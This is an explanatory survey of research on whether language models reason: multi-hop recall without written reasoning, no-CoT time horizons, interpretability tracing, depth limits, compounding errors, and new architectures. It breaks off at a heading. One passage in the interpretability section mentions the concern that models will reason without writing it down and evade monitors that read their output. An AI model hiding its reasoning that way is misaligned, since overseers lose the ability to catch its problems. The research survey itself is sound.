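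Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the 2-hop questions and 34% of the 3-hop questions correctly. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9% correctly, the latter no better than guessing. No model did clearly better than chance on 4-hop questions. Missing knowledge explains few of these errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing.

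The drop at four hops is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. If Gemini had a 60% chance of making each link after the first fact, it would get 0.6² = 36% of 3-hop questions right, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured. It would then get 0.6³, or about 22%, of 4-hop questions right, but its score was near chance. Running out of layers would explain this drop, though the 4-hop questions may also be harder in other ways.

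Success depended on the subject here too. When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on 2-hop questions, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt also saw no strong pattern in which questions Gemini could answer. It got the Pushkin question right but failed to give the number of counties in the state whose number matched Anton Chekhov's age at death.

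Opus 4.5 did much better when the prompt included a table of the possible facts for each hop. When the problem and the tables were repeated, the model answered every 2-hop and 3-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the 4-hop questions. It only had to match an entry in one table with an entry in the next, without recalling any facts. The network can therefore chain at least three lookups in a single forward pass. It seems to have trouble retrieving facts from its weights at the point where it needs them, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 failed less often to draw conclusions when testers repeated the premises.

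Greenblatt also asked models to add up the answers to several unrelated questions, such as the age at which Lord Byron died plus the number of symphonies Bruckner composed. A network can look up these numbers in parallel, since none of them depends on another. Models did better at this than at chaining the same number of facts, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. On sums of six numbers, Gemini came within 10 of the right total about 75% of the time, although the median total was 288. Some of its internal arithmetic must therefore be approximate. A small error does little harm to a sum, but it would ruin a chain of lookups, for example by leading the model to look up element 85 instead of element 86.

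### What meaningless tokens add

Greenblatt's main results for Gemini and Opus 4 used filler tokens. After each question, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300, and then the model had to answer. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but adding them improved the scores considerably.

| Model | 2-hop, no filler | 2-hop, with filler | 3-hop, no filler | 3-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
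| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Unlike a chain of thought, filler isn't chosen by the model, so the model can't use it to write down an intermediate result. The network processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, but it runs every layer at every token, and later positions can use what earlier ones computed. Each extra token therefore allows more computation but adds no layers, so the longest possible sequence of dependent steps stays the same. The extra positions might let the network look up several candidates at once or strengthen a faint signal, but the scores can't show which. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler.

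The Gemini scores are less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the opening of Gemini's reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. If Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter didn't return the text, the scores would be too high. Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate this way at a bit less than 10%. Greenblatt also limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning, and raising the limit barely changed the results. Gemini's failure on 4-hop questions also suggests that it wasn't writing out hidden steps. The unusual set-up could just as well have lowered its scores.

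The Claude results avoid this problem and show the same trend, but progress wasn't steady: Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, which costs a third as much and may be a smaller model. Greenblatt still concluded that latent reasoning had been improving and would continue to improve. This contradicts a 2023 forecast by the researcher Leo Gao that models would still struggle to compose facts.

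### Reasoning measured in minutes

Trivia about elements and state flowers covers only a small part of reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) sampled reasoning much more broadly, testing 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and software tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the output stopped the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

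The result is a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluator METR introduced this measure for models that can write out their reasoning. Here, human time means the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. Ward and colleagues used measured times for some benchmarks, small trials for others, and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest.

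For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a question, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If h were three minutes and b were 1, the model would succeed on 75% of one-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions.

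GPT-5.5's horizon without a chain of thought was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days, which corresponds to growth of between 1.4-fold and 4.5-fold a year. If the central trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

To avoid relying on human times alone, Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the amount of written reasoning a question needs. They gave each question to the reasoning model o3-mini eight times and counted the reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days. The interval is narrower, at 341 to 571 days, partly because the calculation ignores uncertainty in the token counts. By both measures,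 the horizon has been doubling roughly once a year, and dropping any single model made little difference.

METR had earlier found a doubling time of 182 days, about half as long, for software tasks when models could use a chain of thought. The trends separated after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute this to most of the later improvement depending on models' written reasoning, so it disappears when testers forbid that reasoning. The two sets of tasks also differ, which may account for some of the gap.

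A task that takes a person three minutes may require fewer consecutive steps from a network, which can do some of them in parallel. For example, a person adds six numbers one after another, but a network can look up all six at once. This helps reconcile GPT-5.5's horizon with the failures on 4-hop questions, which a person who had the facts could answer in moments. Some of the benchmarks also test factual recall, so part of the trend may reflect better memory. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025), an earlier estimate for mathematics, also used a model to estimate how long the problems take people.

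The three-minute figure may instead be too low, because forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately is an unnatural way to use it. It may also be out of date, since *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Tracing an inference

Scores can show that a network combined two facts, but researchers have to look inside it to learn how. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how the model first worked out internally that Dallas is in Texas, then combined "Texas" with an internal signal to name a capital, and produced "Austin".

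A diagram like this could misrepresent what the network does, so the researchers tested it by changing the network's internal values. On another prompt, which asked for the opposite of "small", they replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model answered "little" instead of "large". On the Dallas prompt, they replaced "Texas" with "California", and the answer changed to Sacramento. A memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so the second step must have taken the state as its input and looked up its capital.

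The same trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Inference and association both contributed to the answer, so a model sometimes uses reasoning and memory together. This suggests how rewording a question could change the answer, since a new phrasing may weaken one route more than the other.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) examined a different kind of rewording by asking the same 2-hop questions in several languages. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and the study found some that pass on the bridge entity in every language and others that do so only in particular languages. Disabling either group made the model assign much lower probability to correct answers. Amplifying the heads fixed some failures without changing the model's weights.

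Those repairs show that the model already had the knowledge and a circuit for using it, but the circuit was too weak to determine the answer. This is direct evidence that a network can contain a working mechanism and still answer wrongly, which tests of behaviour could only suggest. The mechanism also combines heads that work across languages with language-specific ones, which fits neither extreme view.

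More recent methods look for intermediate results without tracing a whole circuit. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares some of a model's internal activity to the thoughts that a person can report and use deliberately. The underlying research used the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activity into words by estimating how small changes in that activity affect the words the model later produces. The translations often name concepts the model is working with, such as the bridge in a 2-hop question, rather than the input or the next token.

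*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public assessment that Anthropic requested from an outside reviewer, accepts the paper's central claim that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results during a forward pass. It expects the lens to be useful in practice, though limited. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported a version of the lens that finds intermediate results more reliably, mainly because it discards activity that gives poor readings.

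### When a network learns to compose

Claude's training is too large and varied to show where such a mechanism comes from, but small models give researchers more control. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained small transformers, networks of the same general design as today's language models, on an invented world of entities and relations. The training data contained single facts and some of the 2-hop conclusions that follow from them. They then tested whether a network could work out the remaining conclusions.

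At first the networks memorized the conclusions in their training data and failed on new ones. After much more training, they began to answer the new ones correctly too, a delayed change that researchers call grokking. As the scores improved, a circuit formed in which the lower layers found the bridge and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. The circuit formed faster when the data contained more 2-hop conclusions for each single fact.

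But the rule the networks had learned was not fully general. Some facts had appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a 2-hop conclusion, and the networks could not combine these facts with each other however long they were trained. In Wang and colleagues' account, the upper layers need their own copy of any fact that serves as a second hop, and training creates that copy only if some 2-hop example requires it. A design that reuses the same layers could avoid the need for a second copy.

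This may be why Balesni and colleagues' models could not combine two invented facts. Those facts had also appeared only on their own, whereas natural facts turn up in many combinations. This explanation is incomplete, because forcing the models to store the facts in the right order of layers did not solve the problem in the larger models. Still, a network can learn a real rule of composition and apply it to conclusions it has never seen, yet fail to apply it to some facts it knows.

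### How far the explanations reach

Researchers understand a few circuits well, but they are far from explaining a whole model. Anthropic's researchers said that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The company's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these work together, but by December 2026, according to Lindsey, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was a concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make problems harder to catch by reading their output. Another was the growing need to find out why models had misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained a similar move that Google DeepMind's team had made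 a year earlier.

Some researchers think the methods are the main obstacle to fuller explanations. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the individual units within a layer, which would make neurons almost impossible to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread early evidence, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

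Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to that fact.

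Readable neurons would make the search for internal logical structure easier, but they wouldn't settle whether it exists. A researcher who knows that one neuron adds "John" still doesn't know how thousands of neurons together carry out an inference, or whether the same neurons do so when the subject changes. The Dallas circuit performs a simple kind of inference, in which one recalled fact leads to another. Contraposition, which caused many of GPT-5.4-mini's contradictions, is a different operation, and a network could chain facts well without being able to perform it.

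## Why might present models be unable to reason reliably?

Better training might stop models from contradicting themselves when a question is reworded, but the contradictions might instead follow from how language models work. Sceptics have given three main reasons to think so: a forward pass may have too few layers for long inferences, small errors may multiply over many steps, and models may match familiar patterns instead of applying rules.

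### Too few layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass can take only a limited number of dependent steps, however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that circuits of threshold gates can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one forward pass, and that the depth of these circuits stays the same as the input grows.

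TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input's length. Roughly, these are the problems that a huge team could solve in a fixed number of rounds with everyone working at once. The proof assumes that the network stores numbers with limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

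Simple deduction falls outside TC⁰ if some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold. Given "magpies are birds", "birds have wings" and many similar statements, deciding whether magpies have wings means checking whether a chain of statements connects "magpie" to "winged". Under the conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one forward pass for inputs of every size. The same limit applies to deduction from rules with several premises, such as "if p and q, then r".

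The words "of every size" matter because a given number of layers can handle inputs up to a certain size, which Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. Their network first records which items are one link apart, then joins those pairs to find all items within two links of each other, then within four, then eight. For n items this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so 32 layers are enough for 128 items and 80 for about 2.1 billion.

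That would make depth almost irrelevant in practice, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n items. This is about two million tokens for 128 items and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the larger case is purely theoretical.

### What written steps add

A chain of thought loosens this limit by adding forward passes, and how much it helps depends on the number of steps the model can write. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compared several numbers of steps for an input of length n.

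| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking one of a fixed set of states through n changes |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results concern slightly idealized transformers, and they show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them.

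He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested whether trained networks could read a list of shuffles of five objects and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as the whole list. They used only the 60 shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps, so a random guess is right 1.67% of the time. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each shuffle scored 100% on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

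Networks that He and colleagues trained to answer without writing anything first could track about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Making a network wider helps much less. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained six-layer networks on the same problem, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles.

Larger models also depend on their written reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the scores of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain lowered scores by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. The experiment shows that the models rely on the chain, but not whether they need it, because nobody knows the best score a single pass could achieve on these problems.

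### Limits that training does not reach

Lack of depth explains few of the failures that testers have found. He and colleagues also described the shuffle problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and gave it to Qwen3 models. Without a chain of thought, even Qwen3-32B did close to chance on lists of four rotations, although a four-layer network trained for the task could track about 30. The Qwen models did just as badly on variants that a circuit of fixed depth can solve at any length, so they had not learned to do what their layers allow.

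Even with its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B solved only 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. Writing out the steps removes a theoretical limit, but the model still has to get each step right.

Depth is even less likely to explain GPT-5.4-mini's errors on contrapositives in CRTBench, since these take only a step or two of inference.

### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has made a different argument, in tweets that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer off every correct path. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

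P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance. LeCun concluded that training can reduce the error rate but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that don't produce their answers token by token.

The same formula has a more hopeful side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

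n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model with an error rate of 1% per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1%, it can manage about 693 steps at the same odds. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes tasks ten times as long possible, though the gain looks tiny on a benchmark of short questions.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can ever be repaired. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

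Dropping the third assumption changes the result completely. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a probability r of noticing and repairing the error at each step. The probability that it is on track then settles at

r / (e + r)

With e = 1% and r = 20%, this is about 95%, however long the task. LeCun's formula is the special case where r = 0. Miranda proposes testing which version fits real systems better, but reports no results. The version with repairs suits a chain of thought, where a corrected mistake does no harm, but not a task in which every move must be correct.

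Errors are easiest to repair when something outside the model detects them. Suppose a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right half the time, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects every wrong step. The model then needs two attempts per step on average, or about 200 in all. Without the checker, it would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to get a whole proof right. This reduction depends on checking each step separately, and a valid step may still not help complete the proof.

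### How long models stay on track

Measurements contradict the assumption of independence in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan. Answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

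Its error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong totals in the conversation record. The models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones, and larger models were no less susceptible. Training on text may cause this, since a passage full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. When models don't write out their reasoning, errors can therefore compound faster than LeCun's formula implies.

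Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

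Models that answered without written reasoning managed no more than six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. The models date from 2025, and adding numbers is easier to do in parallel than most reasoning, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models handle a long proof.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that (1 − e)ⁿ fits the data poorly. They collected about 200,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing lists. In their account, the network gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens at each step. These small inaccuracies add up over the context, and the model picks a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. For one plausible choice of parameters, their formula reduces to

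accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r now stands for the noise rate. The table compares the two formulas, with r = 0.0001 and e chosen so that they agree at length 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When noise accumulates, a model is almost perfect on short tasks and then gets much worse over a fairly narrow range of lengths. Someone who saw only the scores might think it had suddenly lost the ability to reason.

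The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added ordinary numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a single digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula. If they are right, this is a clear case of missing internal logical structure, because a rule of addition should apply in the same way to numbers of any length.

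### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses when puzzles become hard enough, and it became the best-known evidence that these models do not really reason. The study tested models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) says that leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

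Critics soon found problems with the experiment. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, mention that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the scoring may have ignored limits on how much text a model could produce. One of the critics' replies began as a joke, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its points legitimate. Failing an unsolvable puzzle is not evidence of poor reasoning. The output limit matters most for larger puzzles, because n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The 127 moves for seven disks take little space to list, so the limit is a less convincing explanation for failures at that size.

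Raju and Netrapalli suggest that accumulated noise caused the failures, an explanation that fitted the results well and also covers the smaller puzzles. They gave models an explicit rule for choosing each move, relabelled the disks so that a memorized solution would not help, and saw the same collapse. The models did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle, so an inability to do so can't have caused the failures.

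Meyerson and colleagues then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write a long chain of thought. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned only the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of faulty reasoning.

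If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the probability that the right one gets k votes ahead first is

P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in 100 million. A million-move task would then succeed about 99% of the time, but without voting it would almost never succeed. GPT-4.1 mini made errors on fewer than 1% of moves, so a lead of three was enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the cost manageable.

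Voting also needs some independence between attempts at the same step. In a trial on 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same position wrong in two separate runs. During the full task, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also started with the strategy and the division into steps. The result shows that unreliable steps can make up a reliable process, but not that the model could have found the strategy. Much of the reliability comes from software outside the network.

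### Familiar patterns

The third argument is that models recognize problems they have seen and adapt the remembered solutions. Mirzadeh and colleagues made an influential case for this in 2024 with *GSM-Symbolic*, a variant of a well-known set of school mathematics problems. As Malek and colleagues summarize it, changing the numbers or adding irrelevant information lowered common models' scores. A model that applied the same rules regardless of the numbers should not score lower when they change, although new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

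Malek and colleagues avoided that complication by making problems easier. They took 97 famous puzzles, changed each just enough to make it trivial, and called the results "unpuzzles". One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

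The chameleons can't all become the same colour. At each meeting, two colours lose one chameleon each and the third gains two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons shared a colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so those counts must have differed by a multiple of three at the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4. The unpuzzle changes the 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

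The models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1, did well on the original puzzles but often failed the easier unpuzzles, sometimes by repeating steps from the solution to the harder problem. Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. Every model did better on these versions, so at least some failures came from remembering the original puzzle rather than from being unable to solve the easy one.

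Avoiding familiar words helped here but caused contradictions in Zhou and colleagues' tests. In both cases, the wording affected an inference that should have depended only on the logic.

A small test suggests the tendency persisted in later models. For *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions about logic and circuits, some of which gave a familiar symbol a new meaning. Engineers usually write "A and B" as AB, and "A or B" as A + B. One question defined AB to mean A + B and asked the models to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct only under the usual meaning.

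Claude Haiku 4.5 got that question right, but it rejected another redefinition. Overall, Claude and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90% and Gemini scored 80%. Only about seven questions had redefinitions, and each model missed one or two, so the test shows that the error still occurred but not how common it was.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey many such results in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They sort failures by the kind of reasoning involved (intuitive, formal or physical) and by whether the failure is fundamental, specific to one application, or a lack of robustness. Fundamental failures come from the design of language models and affect many tasks. Robustness failures occur when a model does well on a question but fails after a minor change to it. The contradictions on CRTBench are robustness failures.

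A survey by Song and colleagues reports several proposed causes of reasoning failures. Training to predict the next token rewards likely continuations over careful reasoning, attention spreads too thinly on complex tasks, and models learn human biases from text and from the people who rate their answers. These "fundamental" failures need not be permanent. According to the survey, GPT-3 mostly failed standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, while GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many of them, though small changes to the questions could still make them fail. The survey's collection of failures doesn't measure how often models fail, because researchers looked for the failures deliberately and tested models of very different ages.

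### Impossibility, cost and history

Only the argument from depth shows that something is impossible, and it depends on unproven conjectures. If they hold, no fixed network can make inferences of unlimited length in a single forward pass. A model that can write out its reasoning can get past this limit, but it has to write more steps as the problem grows.

Errors also compound across reasoning steps, though a system can reduce them by checking its work, making several attempts and voting on the answer. These remedies work well against random slips, but voting does not help when a model tends to repeat the same mistake. If most attempts at the chameleon unpuzzle reproduce the famous proof, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Systematic errors from pattern matching are therefore a more serious obstacle to reliability than a small random error rate.

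The evidence for pattern matching comes from particular models, most of them now old. The scores in *GSM-Symbolic* and *The Illusion of Thinking*, like the unpuzzle results, come from models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro still fell back on a familiar meaning, but no theorem implies that later models must do the same.

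## Could a new architecture supply the structure?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually produces its answer one token at a time, and contains no explicit rules of logic. Researchers have tried to change each of these features. Some run the same layers repeatedly, and some feed the network's internal states back into it instead of words. Others make the system search for an answer that satisfies many constraints at once, or combine a network with explicit rules.

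### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer with 24 layers has 24 separate sets of weights. A looped transformer might have 12 layers and run through them twice. If h is the network's internal state and F is the shared block of layers, each pass computes

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ)

and the network takes its answer from the final state.

Reusing the weights should make reasoning more uniform. A looped network can look up "magpies are birds" on one pass and "birds have wings" on the next with the same weights, so it doesn't need the second copies of facts that Wang, Yue and colleagues found in their small transformers. It can also make more passes for longer chains of reasoning. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes a looped network that was trained on problems of up to 12 hops and solved some longer ones when researchers ran it for extra passes.

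The benefit is less dependable on ordinary benchmarks. In one comparison from the survey, every network was trained on 250 billion tokens and ran 24 layers in total. A looped network with 12 distinct layers averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for an ordinary network, though it was worse at predicting text. Looped networks with 8, 6 and 4 distinct layers scored 0.9 points lower, 0.5 points higher and 4.5 points lower than the ordinary network, respectively.

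Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what looping does for text prediction. Suppose a network has N₁ parameters (another name for weights) outside the loop and N₂ inside it, and makes r passes. It then predicts text about as well as an ordinary network with this many parameters:

N₁ + r⁰·⁴⁶ × N₂

An exponent of 1 would mean that each pass helps as much as a new block of layers, and an exponent of 0 would mean that extra passes add nothing. At 0.46, four passes are equivalent to about 1.9 blocks. In one example, a looped network with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

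Looped networks are also harder to train. Each layer adds a correction to the internal state. Corrections from N independent layers partly cancel, so their total grows roughly as √N. A repeated layer tends to push the state in the same direction each time, so the total grows as N and can become much larger than the original signal. *Loop-μP* (2026) therefore multiplies each correction by 1/N instead of 1/√N.

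Even a well-trained loop has no component that forces the same answer to two wordings of a question. These experiments measured accuracy and text prediction, so they don't show whether looping reduces contradictions.

### Reasoning without words and searching for an answer

A model that writes a chain of thought has to reduce its internal state to a single token at every step. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips this and feeds the state from the last layer back in as the next input. That state can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to choose one until it can rule out others. In the original experiments with GPT-2, Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required search, but worse on school mathematics. It also leaves no written steps for people to check.

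Coconut adds new positions to the sequence, whereas looping runs more layers at the existing positions. Le and colleagues point out that a system can do both, and recommend measuring the two effects separately.

LeCun's objection to answering token by token leads to a different proposal, the energy-based model. A network gives every pair of a question x and a possible answer y a number E(x, y), called its energy, which should be low when the two fit together. The system then looks for the answer with the lowest energy:

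ŷ = argmin E(x, y)

Consistency should come from this search, which scores the whole answer at once and can revise any part of it. In the earlier example of three weighted statements about magpies that can't all be true, the energy could be the total weight of the statements an answer rejects, plus a huge penalty for a contradiction. The answer with the lowest energy would then reject only the statement with the lowest weight, which matches the MaxSAT solver's result.

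But an energy-based model has to learn E from data, and it may fail to give some contradictions a high energy. The search can also get stuck on an answer that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall. Energy-based transformers that researchers described in 2025 had fewer than a billion parameters.

Diffusion language models also treat the answer as a whole. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order, so the end of an answer can influence its beginning. In 2025, a diffusion model called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as the ordinary Llama 3 8B. World models learn to predict how a situation will change, so a system can simulate actions before choosing one. Most published examples deal with video, games or robots.

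Benchmarks such as CRTBench measure whether a model contradicts itself across questions posed separately. Making one answer coherent doesn't solve this problem, because a model could search carefully for the best answer to each question and still give answers that conflict.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-known recent attempt to build better reasoning into a network came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, called chain of thought "a crutch" and proposed doing the reasoning internally with two small modules that run at different speeds. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the fast module's result:

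z_fast ← f_fast(z_fast, z_slow, x), repeated T times
z_slow ← f_slow(z_slow, z_fast), once

An ordinary looped network often settles into a stable state after a few steps, and further steps change almost nothing. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), each update of the slow module gives the fast module a new context, which restarts its computation. An outer loop repeats this procedure up to 16 times, starting each time from the previous internal state. During training, the researchers compare the model's answer with the correct one after every round. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculated that this amounts to 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers of computation.

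HRM had 27 million parameters and learned each kind of task from about 1,000 examples, with no earlier training on text. It solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and found the shortest path through 74.5% of large mazes. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested solved none of these puzzles or mazes. The paper also reports nearly perfect Sudoku performance when HRM was trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

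Sudoku is a good test of one kind of consistency, since every digit has to fit its row, column and block. When Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate states, the model seemed to try digits and backtrack from dead ends. But it had learned to do this only for Sudoku, and solving mazes took a separately trained network.

HRM's result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar rules, attracted the most attention. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini at its highest setting.

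### Testing where the score came from

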